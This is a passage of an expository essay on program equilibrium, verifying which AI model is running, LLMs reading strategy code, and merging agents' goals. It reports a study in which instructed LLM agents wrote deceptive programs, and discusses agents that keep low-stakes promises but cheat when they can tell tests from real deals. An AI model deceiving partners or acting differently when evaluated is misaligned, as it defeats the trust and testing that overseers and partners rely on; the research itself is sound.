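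The forum post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* restates the argument in terms of time, replacing "provably cooperates" with, roughly, "has always cooperated before". Each player then defects only if the other has defected earlier, so neither player can be the first to defect.

Barasz and colleagues gave their programs unlimited time, but no real computer can search through every possible proof. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only proofs of up to *k* characters. A proof about such programs has to mention *k*, but writing a billion takes only ten digits, so the proof grows much more slowly than the limit. Once *k* is large enough, the proof fits within the limit. The theorem shows that such a *k* exists but doesn't give its value.

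Searching is also slow, because a program that tries every string of characters in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the order of the search doesn't affect the result. If both programs try the proof of this theorem first, they will finish in a fraction of a second. Programs by different authors would need a more flexible search.

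Two DUPOCs are a program equilibrium if the proof system is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. Row's DUPOC then never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Column can get 3 by submitting a program that provably cooperates, and at most 1 with any other program.

Critch and colleagues suggest that companies could do something similar. Each company adopts a firm policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, and lets the other inspect its rules, culture and staff. Both then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. With both policies in place, the statement is self-fulfilling, even though it is not a contract and adds no enforcement.

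### Small changes to the condition

CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates by default. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks friendlier than DUPOC. Because a proof that both defect would make both defect, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, another forum post, concludes that when several predictions would each be self-fulfilling, a program's designer has to specify which ones the program should look for first.

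The outcome of DUPOC playing against CUPOD was an open problem until 2026. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. The two programs look the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, which suggested that they would make opposite moves. But the symmetry is incomplete, because the two words also appear in the system that checks the proofs and are not swapped there.

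Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the problem with a proof system in which swapping the symbols for the two moves makes no difference. One of its axioms states that the symbols stand for 0 and 1, but not which is which, so swapping them turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns DUPOC into CUPOD and vice versa, which gives the same match with the players' positions exchanged and every move reversed. That is possible only if the two programs make opposite moves. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects. With the standard payoffs, DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0, whatever the limit on proof length.

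Duclaux and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The work took about two months and produced about 159,000 lines of code. The researchers designed the definitions and the structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code.

They also found an error in the 2022 paper. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect", and had stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Given a large enough *k*, it actually defects against every program. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so if the program is going to defect, "if I cooperate, the other will defect" is true whatever the other program does. A proof that the program will defect would therefore make it defect, and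 by Löb's theorem, such a proof again exists. A program with the opposite rule, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will cooperate", works as intended.

DUPOC gets 3 against a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' *PrudentBot* avoids this loss by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. With no limit on proof length, two PrudentBots cooperate. With a limit, each has to prove that the other's search would fail, and that proof may be too long for its own limit. Duclaux and colleagues traced this case and several others to an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Depending on the answer, two PrudentBots with equal limits either both cooperate or both defect. A program's commitment to act unless it finds a proof can therefore be harder to verify than a commitment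 to act if it finds one.

### Cooperating by simulation

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but a program can still run one to see what it does. However, if Row's program runs Column's, which in turn runs Row's, neither ever finishes.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solved this with a little randomness. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. Here ε is set in the program's code and is not the slip rate from the previous section. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one run cooperates without looking. Every earlier run then copies that move, so both programs cooperate. Each player's chain averages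 1/ε runs, or 20 runs at ε = 0.05.

The value of ε can't be too high, or it will pay to defect. Suppose Column submits a program that cooperates with Row's with probability *p*. Row's program then cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*. It copies a separate run of Column's program, so the two final moves are independent, and Column's average payoff is

$$3pq+5(1-p)q+(1-p)(1-q)\;=\;1+4\varepsilon+(3-5\varepsilon)p-(1-\varepsilon)p^2$$

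At *p* = 1, Column's payoff is 3. Column can't do better by lowering *p* if the payoff is still rising, or at least level, when *p* reaches 1. The slope there is (3 − 5ε) − 2(1 − ε) = 1 − 3ε, so ε must be at most one third. At ε = 0.4, for example, Column does best by cooperating five times out of six, for a payoff of about 3.02.

Oesterheld's 2022 note gives a limit of two thirds because it uses a payoff of 4, instead of 5, for defecting against a cooperator.

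Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with each simulation acting as an earlier round. The numbers also match if 1 − ε replaces the discount factor δ. In the repeated game, a player facing tit for tat can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. For this to be no better than earning 3 every round, δ must satisfy 5 ≤ 3 + 3δ. So δ must be at least two thirds, which corresponds to an ε of at most one third.

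The program works less well with more than two players. With three, each run that doesn't stop has to simulate two other programs. If ε, the chance that a run stops, is below one half, each run starts more than one new run on average, and the simulations may never end.

### When different programs meet

Oesterheld's 2022 note also shows that proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other. The simulation-based program copies DUPOC's action. A proof that the simulation-based program will cooperate would therefore make DUPOC cooperate, and the simulation-based program would do the same, so Löb's theorem applies as before. The table gives the payoffs for ε = 0.05 and a large *k*, with the left program's payoff listed first.

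| | Copy-matching | DUPOC | Simulation-based | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-matching** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1.2, 0.95 | 1, 1 |
| **DUPOC** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Simulation-based** | 0.95, 1.2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0.95, 1.2 |

The simulation-based program loses a little to defectors because it sometimes cooperates without checking what the other program does, but it needs no proofs. Two players can each choose either this program or DUPOC without agreeing on which to use, so they have much less to settle in advance than players who rely on exact copies.

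### Almost any bargain can be an equilibrium

Kalai and colleagues asked which outcomes conditional commitments can support in general. In one of their examples, two players each choose whether to fight or give way. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. The best equal bargain is to toss a coin for the 10, which is worth 5 each on average. If they randomize separately, they sometimes both fight or both give way, so they can average at most about 3.1 each. Tennenholtz's 2004 theorem covers only outcomes where the players randomize separately.

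Kalai and colleagues' theorem also covers the coin toss. They proved that every finite two-player game has a set of commitment devices that can support the same equilibrium payoffs as the folk theorems for patient players in repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are all the payoffs that a lottery over the outcomes can produce and that give each player at least 1. The devices are voluntary, so either player can play the game without committing.

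To construct the devices, the proof has each player submit a proposed lottery, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the proposals match, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole part of the sum, and use the remainder to draw the outcome. If Row submits 0.7 and Column 0.6, the remainder is 0.3. As long as one player picks its number at random, every remainder is equally likely, so the other can't bias the draw. If the proposals differ, each player uses its fallback move, which forces the lowest possible payoff on the other. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves a related theorem for players with private information, using devices that reveal the information when agreed conditions are met.

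The theorem supports almost every bargain, including bad ones. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a program can do no better than defect against one that always defects. Lopsided bargains are equilibria too. Suppose the proposed lottery gives a one-third chance of mutual cooperation and a two-thirds chance that Row cooperates while Column defects. Row averages 1 and Column about 4.3. Row would also get 1 by refusing, so it gains nothing by doing so, and a device that accepts only this bargain works much like a threat.

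The players still have to settle on one of these equilibria. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The players are unlikely to settle on the same equilibrium without talking, but cheap talk is probably enough. Commitment devices of this kind therefore help players bind themselves much more than they help them agree on terms.

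Duclaux and colleagues simulated which equilibrium a population of programs would reach. They matched eight programs at random, including DUPOC, CUPOD and two that always make the same move, and let programs that earned more than average become more common. There were equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation. A few DUPOCs in a population of defectors lose nothing against the defectors and gain whenever they meet each other. The result depends on the choice of programs, though at least 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation in three variations. It also assumes that programs can read all of each other's code. With only partial information, full cooperation appeared only above a certain level of transparency.

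### What coherence contributes

None of these programs has goals. The copy-matching program compares two texts, and DUPOC searches for a proof without referring to the payoffs. If the fruit trader with circular preferences submitted either program, Column would have as much reason to rely on it as if a perfectly coherent agent had submitted it. Kalai and colleagues give the human example of a divorce in which each side can hire a lawyer. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. Each side only needs to know what type of lawyer the other has hired, even if the other client is muddled or furious.

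Coherence matters more when an agent chooses its program. The fruit trader could have as much trouble choosing a lottery to propose as choosing a fruit. A careless agent might submit CUPOD because it sounds friendly.

Once an agent has submitted its program, it no longer needs time consistency or plan consistency. Parfit's hitchhiker could get home if a program controlled his bank account and the driver could read its code and see that it would pay her on arrival. He would still prefer to keep the money once he was home, but the program would pay anyway. This works only if he can't replace the program during the drive and the code she read is the code that runs. Program games assume both conditions, but in practice somebody has to guarantee them, and a coherent hitchhiker has as much reason to tamper with the program as an incoherent one.

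Run-to-run consistency helps in all these cases. If Column's program cooperates in only 99% of runs, Row's DUPOC will not find a proof that it always cooperates, so DUPOC defects every time. Critch and colleagues offer a probabilistic version that looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. With *q* = 0.99, two of these programs both cooperate at least 98% of the time.

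Simulation-based programs can run any erratic program, but slips build up along the chain of simulations. Suppose each run that should cooperate, real or simulated, defects by accident with probability *s*. If *x* is the probability that a run ends in cooperation, then *x* = (1 − *s*)(ε + (1 − ε)*x*), which gives

$$x=\frac{(1-s)\,\varepsilon}{1-(1-s)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The table shows how often each of two such programs cooperates with the other, and the average payoff an unconditional defector would get against one that never slips.

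| ε | Cooperation at *s* = 1% | Cooperation at *s* = 10% | Payoff to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 83% | 31% | 1.2 |
| **0.1** | 91% | 47% | 1.4 |
| **0.3** | 97% | 73% | 2.2 |

Erratic programs need a high ε to keep the chains short, so they give more away to defectors than reliable programs, which can use a low ε and give away very little. Here, run-to-run consistency clearly reduces what a program loses by committing. Mistakes cause the same problem in tit for tat, except that here the retaliation happens inside the simulations, before either program has made a real move.

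Proof-based programs also depend on soundness, a kind of consistency that concerns what a system accepts as true, not what it wants or does. If the proof system can prove a contradiction, it can prove anything, including that a defector will cooperate. DUPOC would then cooperate with every program, and get 0 against defectors while they got 5. Even a system free of contradictions may accept a false statement, and Column could exploit that by writing a program that the system wrongly proves to be cooperative. An agent that judges its partner's code informally, as a language model might, has no guarantee of soundness.

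## What does it cost to show another agent what you will do?

The driver in the desert could trust a program that controlled the hitchhiker's bank account because she could read the program's code. *Legibility* is how easily another party can inspect an agent and work out what it will do, and it is separate from coherence. A neural network might rank every outcome consistently and still store that ranking in billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. The fruit trader with circular preferences could delegate a decision to ten lines of code that anyone can follow. Coherence makes it easier for an agent to show that it is bound only when it makes the agent easier to read or test.

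### Why no method can check every program

Column cannot have a checker that takes any program and correctly reports whether it will cooperate. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

To see why, we can take any program M and write a new program that runs M and then cooperates. The new program cooperates only if M eventually finishes. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

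*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites the theorem as one reason program equilibrium has been hard to put into practice. But the theorem applies only to a checker that has to handle every program, and Row can choose one that is easy to check. If the program has no loops and reads only two yes-or-no facts, such as whether Column has paid a deposit and whether the deadline has passed, Column can try all four cases. Twenty such facts give about a million cases, which a computer can still run through quickly. A checker may also give up on hard cases, as DUPOC does when it finds no proof and defects.

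A language model that writes a reply of limited length always finishes, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to it either. But it has too many possible inputs to test them all. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes), there are 10^50 possible prompts of just ten tokens.

### What the weights will do

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. Lin and colleagues explain why one network can't simply take another's weights as input. There may be billions of them, and if each network takes the other's weights as input, any growth in one requires growth in the other. Weights are also a poor description of behaviour. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does. A layer of ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders without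 changing the network's behaviour.

Column might therefore judge a model by its record rather than its weights, but then it has to know that the model answering is the one with the good record.

### Which weights are running

A company that sells access to a model can save money by quietly running a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that did not statistically match those of the original weights.

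The strictest check is a cryptographic proof. The provider publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights and attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it from the prompt. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 0.02 seconds per token, and cost 6.4 cents. An earlier system, running on different hardware, needed about 0.39 seconds per token for a model less than half that size, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

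Six cents is negligible in a deal worth a few dollars or more, but the proofs have other drawbacks. A proof requires the model to give exactly the same reply whenever it gets the same prompt and random seed. Models don't always do this in ordinary use, because rounding errors vary with the hardware and with the other requests being processed, and one changed token can change everything after it. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version in whole-number arithmetic, which does. This version's preferred next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text, so a partner who had tested the original would be dealing with a slightly different model. The proofs would also leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses. Solberg reports that FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, keeps the weights hidden, but by default it checks only one token.

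Trusted hardware slows a program down much less. A special chip isolates the program and signs a statement of which code is running, a process called *remote attestation*. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) puts the slowdown for language models at no more than 7%. But the partner has to trust the chip's maker, and attackers have extracted secrets from such chips by observing timing and memory use.

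Some lighter checks take even less time. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its method adds about 1% to a model's running time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces a 388-second proof with one that takes milliseconds, by revealing only the values along a path through the network. Checking one path presumably gives a weaker guarantee than checking the whole computation.

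A partner who has the weights can also run the model again. *DiFR* (2025) tests whether the differences between the two runs are small enough to be rounding noise. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, needs only the text of the provider's replies. It measures how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model, allows for legitimate differences in settings, and counts the replies that still look odd. When a provider used another model for 10% of replies, 200 requests revealed the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. In one test, the method never detected a swap to an older version of the same model.

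Bruckner identifies models by asking for a single word, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Language models don't choose randomly, and each has its own consistent bias. For a typical question, a model's most common answer made up 71% of its replies. Using ten such tasks in four languages, Bruckner could set a test that wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors.

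| Method | Reported cost | What the checker relies on |
|---|---|---|
| **Full proof** (Solberg) | 41 to 50 times the computing time of the reply | Cryptography |
| **Trusted hardware** (Schlegel and Sun) | Up to 7% more computing time | The chip's maker |
| **Text audit** (*API-TAIL*) | Under $0.16 in fees and 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor | A copy of the weights |
| **One-word answers** (Bruckner) | About $0.21 per model | Access to a genuine copy |

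Steady habits make a model easy to identify, even when those habits make it fail at a task, such as saying 42 whenever someone asks for a random number.

### What surrounds the weights

An agent with the right weights can still receive the wrong instructions, or a person can overrule its output. *Omega*, a system described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), therefore produces a signed report that covers the model, any add-on weights, the agent's code, the software that coordinates it and the user's input. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simpler check, tried in a simulation, that blocks an agent from starting if its model, tools or standing instructions differ from the approved versions. It does not recheck agents that the request reaches later.

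Identity credentials don't replace these checks. An agent can hold valid credentials while running a compromised model, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a proof that some code is safe doesn't show that the live agent is running that code. It also notes that attestation shows which code is running, but tells a partner little if they don't know what the code contains. For secret code, the survey suggests having a language model inspect it inside the protected hardware and publish a score tied to the code's fingerprint.

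### Leskelä's routes to credibility

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä also considers an inspector that both sides trust as one way for future AIs to make commitments when no common authority governs them.

**Transparent design.** Early writing on AI safety often assumed that advanced AIs would have elegant designs that other AIs could read. Leskelä thinks systems built with current methods may stay as messy and opaque as brains. They could even be less believable than people, who share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living together. AIs might later redesign themselves to be readable because being trusted is useful, in which case early systems would find it harder to make commitments than their successors. But a readable design may restrict an agent's other abilities, and it can't rule out a trick the agent set up in its surroundings before the redesign.

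**A shared arbitrator.** AIs that can't read each other could jointly build a far more capable system to examine them all. If they all watch the construction, none can secretly bias it. The arbitrator would only judge whether commitments were sincere, so it would need no power to punish. But it might require enormous resources. Human brains are far larger than a nematode worm's, which has 302 neurons, yet after years of effort people still understand little of how those neurons produce the worm's behaviour. The arbitrator might therefore have to be vastly larger than the agents it examined, and it would have to grow as they did. Leskelä is unsure that the gains from trade would justify the resources.

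**Networks of trust.** Suppose A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before. A and C can then make agreements through B. This takes little effort where such links already exist, but an error becomes more likely as the chain gets longer. If each link judges correctly 90% of the time, and one wrong judgement makes a promise worthless, *p* is 0.81 for two links, 0.35 for ten and 0.31 for eleven. Column cooperates in the turn-taking game only if *p* is above one third, so it should refuse a promise that reaches it through eleven links.

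Leskelä also considers automatic devices and delegation. A simple device is easy to understand, but it can't represent a complicated contract and may misfire in unexpected conditions, as when unusual weather nearly set off a nuclear launch. A principal can also send a delegate with different incentives, such as a manager whose only job is to keep the company in the market. The other side then has to verify the delegate's incentives, which may be no easier than verifying the principal's.

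Leskelä concludes that commitment will be easy between some pairs of agents and hard between others, depending on things like location, design and history. Coherent goals matter mainly for transparent design, where a short, explicit utility function would give a partner less to read.

### Can language models read strategies?

If an agent puts its decision into readable code, its partner still has to understand the code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this with 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A language model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check the prediction.

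They also made the task harder by removing comments and class names, and then by replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table shows how often some of the models were right.

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3**, step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
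| **Mistral Small**, step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small**, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, which suggests that they were following the logic of the code. Writing out their reasoning helped every model that the researchers tested with and without it.

Models did significantly worse on the 85 programs that use chance. Part of the reason may be that even perfect understanding of such a program isn't enough to predict each run. A program that cooperates 95% of the time in each round will cooperate in all ten rounds only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599), so someone who understood it perfectly and predicted ten rounds of cooperation would still be wrong in about 40% of runs. Inconsistency between runs therefore limits how much a partner can learn from code, however readable the code is.

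An accuracy of 88% would be enough for many bargains, since keeping promises becomes worthwhile at two thirds. But the 239 programs came from a public library, and nobody wrote them to fool a reader. Models released since then can probably read code better, but they can also write more deceptive code.

### When models write programs for one another

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write the programs themselves. In each of ten rounds, two agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played a ten-step game. Each agent could see the other's previous program, and the programs could read each other as they ran. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

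The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. Every type of agent generally did best when paired with a cooperative one. The other types exploited the cooperative agents to some degree, but the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Only the deceptive agents often wrote programs meant mainly to mislead.

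The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximizers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable.

All these agents had the same weights and differed only in their instructions, so a partner could not have used a cryptographic proof that Kimi K2 was running to tell an honest agent from a deceptive one. The partner could have learned more by reading the program.

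The programs read each other's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, settling on variants of tit for tat, which need only the other player's past moves. When players meet repeatedly, checking past conduct is apparently an easier substitute for reading code, though it doesn't help in a single deal between strangers.

Lin and colleagues used language models similarly, but in games where both players get the same payoff. One agent's program stays fixed while o4-mini reads it, writes a program to go with it, and revises that program after seeing errors and scores. The agents then swap roles. In one game, both players get 11 if they choose the best pair of moves, but lose 30 if only one of them plays its move from the second-best pair instead. The agents found the best pair almost at once. They were less reliable at gathering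 food together on a grid, where some attempts came close to the best possible score but the average score varied widely. Nobody could gain by cheating in these games, so the results show that readable programs help agents coordinate but don't show whether they make promises credible.

### Cooperating on partial information

Most agents will know something about each other without seeing all of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues examined how much they need to know in a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight possible programs. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got −1. Each program received the probability that it was facing each of the possible programs. It cooperated if the total probability of those it was willing to cooperate with reached a threshold called its *caution*.

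Cooperation appeared suddenly as the information improved. At a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome when signals about behaviour removed 47% of the uncertainty about the other program. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 14% for signals about behaviour and 7% for signals about similarities in the code. Programs that required certainty needed full information. Whether there is a single sharp threshold depends on an unsolved problem about proof lengths, but full cooperation appeared at high transparency either way.

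In 2023, Oesterheld and several colleagues studied cooperation based on similarity. As Duclaux and colleagues describe it, each program receives only one number, a measure of how similar the two programs are, and chooses how likely it is to cooperate. In a simple version of this idea, both players get the same verdict, "similar" or "different", and cooperate only if it is "similar". If two matching programs get that verdict 90% of the time, each averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points with the standard payoffs. A defector that passes as similar with probability *f* averages 5*f* + (1 − *f*) = 1 + 4*f*. This is less than 2.8 as long as *f* is below 45%, so even a fairly crude measure can support cooperation.

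Two copies of an incoherent agent are as similar as two copies of a coherent one. The similarity measure needs to change when an agent's conduct does. A measure that compared only weights would treat the honest and deceptive Kimi K2 agents as identical. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes any move the player chooses. Then, if neither player picks its program at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

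### When consistency makes testing cheaper

A partner who can't inspect an agent can still test it, and this takes far fewer trials if the agent behaves consistently from run to run. If Row always does the same thing in the same situation, one trial shows what it will do there. If Row's behaviour varies, Column needs 29 trials without a broken promise to be 95% confident that Row breaks fewer than 10% of its promises, and 299 to be equally confident that it breaks fewer than 1%.

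Preference coherence helps Column predict choices that it hasn't tested. There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, and an agent with no consistent ranking could surprise Column on any of them. If the agent has one fixed ranking and reports it accurately, Column can recover the whole ranking by sorting, which takes fewer than 4,000 comparisons. Coherence probably saves less testing with current language models, since their rankings are less reliable for closely matched options and they don't always act on the preferences they state.

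These savings disappear if the agent can tell a test from a real deal. An agent that keeps every promise worth less than $1,000 and breaks every promise worth more is consistent, but ten thousand trials at $10 each would not expose it. Leskelä expects most agents to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they will do later. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing can deter opportunism only if the agent can't distinguish the tests from the real situation, and they connect this to AI systems that recognize when they are being evaluated.

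Coherence can then make testing less informative. A muddled agent that planned to cheat might slip during a trial and reveal its plan, while one that kept consistently to its plan would behave well until it could gain by cheating. Column could test Row at the same stakes as the deal, but it would lose a lot if Row failed. Column might do better to ask Row to put its decision into a program short enough to read, and to show that this is the program it is running.

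## Is it cheaper to merge two agents' goals than to exchange promises?

A program short enough for Column to read can settle one decision. Agents that deal with each other often would need a new program for each deal, and someone would have to check every one. Merging could avoid this. In the plan Wei Dai proposed in 2008, two agents build a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of their utility functions, give it everything they own and know, and leave all later decisions to it. If both agents do hand over everything, neither will have the means to cheat.

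### What each step saves

| Step | Cost it affects | What is left of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose the weights** | Agreeing on terms | One negotiation instead of many, but with everything at stake |
| **Build the successor together** | Showing that the restriction holds | One inspection, of code that both agents watched being written |
| **Hand over all resources** | Binding oneself | No deposits or fines, but no way to withdraw either |
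| **Let the successor act** | Carrying out the terms | The work itself, with no partner to monitor |

Merging two agents' goals uses many resources once, while exchanging promises uses a few on every deal. If a merger takes 60 points and each exchange of promises takes 2, merging uses fewer points in total when the agents expect more than 30 deals. Strangers who will meet only once would use fewer points by exchanging promises.

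### Why a weighted sum?

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a weighted sum is the only possibility. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, sets out the premises. Both agents and their successor satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so each maximizes expected utility. All three use the same probabilities. And whenever both agents are indifferent between two prospects, the successor is indifferent too. Its utility function must then be

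$$U_{\text{successor}} = c + w_{\text{Row}}\,U_{\text{Row}} + w_{\text{Column}}\,U_{\text{Column}}$$

where *c* is a constant that affects no choice. The proof rests on a simple idea. Because of the indifference condition, the successor's score for a prospect can depend only on the two agents' scores. All three also score a coin flip between two outcomes at the average of the outcomes' scores. The only formulas that always turn averages into averages are weighted sums plus a constant. The premises allow negative weights, but these disappear if the successor must also prefer whatever both agents prefer.

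Suppose a successor controls both moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with weight *w* on Row's points and 1 − *w* on Column's.

| Outcome | Row, Column | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Only Row defects** | 5, 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| **Only Column defects** | 0, 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the successor cooperates on both sides without needing a promise, fine or court. If Row's weight is above 0.6, the successor has Row exploit Column in every round. Column would then get 0, less than the 1 it gets without a merger, so it would never agree to such a weight.

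### The weights are the bargain

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) points out that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose Row and Column share ten hours on a supercomputer, and each values *x* hours at √*x*. The successor divides the hours between them in the ratio of the squared weights, so equal weights give them 5 hours each. If Row doubles all its utility figures, its own choices don't change, because they depend only on the figures' relative sizes. But the successor now gives it 8 hours, as if its weight had risen from one half to two thirds.

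Peitler and Schlag remove this loophole by rescaling each utility function so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. The split then depends on which outcomes they count. If they count only the outcomes now available, Row and Column get 5 hours each. If they count every conceivable outcome, and Row can conceive of having 40 hours while Column's limit is 10, ten hours score only 0.5 for Row, and Row gets 2 hours. Both rules follow from axioms that look reasonable, and Row and Column would disagree about which to adopt.

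Row can also lie about the shape of its utility function. If it reports that every hour is worth the same to it, and the successor rescales over the available outcomes, Row gets 7.5 hours instead of 5. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems of building a jointly owned machine. Another is what each side would get without a deal. Suppose Row would get 7 hours and Column 1, with the other two lost in the struggle between them. Any weight for Row between about 0.60 and 0.75 then leaves neither worse off. Column gets both extra hours at the bottom of that range, and Row gets both at the top.

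Bargaining theory has rules for picking a point. John Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here it gives Row about 8.1 hours, equivalent to a weight of 0.67. Peitler and Schlag note that the outcomes selected by this rule across different problems don't fit a single expected-utility ranking, but two agents could use it once to set their weights. They would still have to agree on the rule, and Row would still gain by exaggerating how well it could do alone.

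Sometimes the weights don't determine the split. If every hour is worth the same to both agents, the successor gives all ten hours to the agent with the larger weight, but if the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all possible splits. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the successor prefers one split.

### When the agents make different forecasts

Harsanyi assumed that the agents agree on probabilities. Suppose instead that Row puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80% and Column puts it at 20%. Their successor will have a cake to divide tomorrow. Each agent values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0.

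Halving the cake gives each of them 20. They could instead agree that Row gets the whole cake if it rains and Column gets it if it doesn't. Each then expects 0.8 × 30 = 24, so both prefer the bet. In Critch's original version, the agents disagree about what a robot's camera will see, with forecasts of 90% and 10%, and each expects 27 from the bet.

An ordinary maximizer with fixed weights won't carry out this bet. When it cuts the cake, it already knows the weather, so the forecasts no longer matter. Whatever the weather, it gives Row the whole cake if Row's weight is above two thirds, gives it to Column if Row's weight is below one third, and otherwise cuts it in half.

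Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that a group must take its beliefs from a single member if it meets certain conditions. The group's beliefs must depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. It must also adopt any belief they all share and never choose an option when every member prefers another. Philippe Mongin's theorems of the 1990s reach a similar conclusion for any group that maximizes expected utility and respects unanimous preferences. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, says that such a group becomes a dictatorship when its members' beliefs differ.

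Critch's solution is to let the weights move. If a plan can't be improved for one agent without making it worse for the other, then the successor must judge each agent's prospects by that agent's own beliefs. It must also multiply each agent's weight by the probability which that agent gave to what the successor then observed. After rain, Row's share of the total weight becomes

$$w'_{\text{Row}}=\frac{w_{\text{Row}}\times 0.8}{w_{\text{Row}}\times 0.8+w_{\text{Column}}\times 0.2}$$

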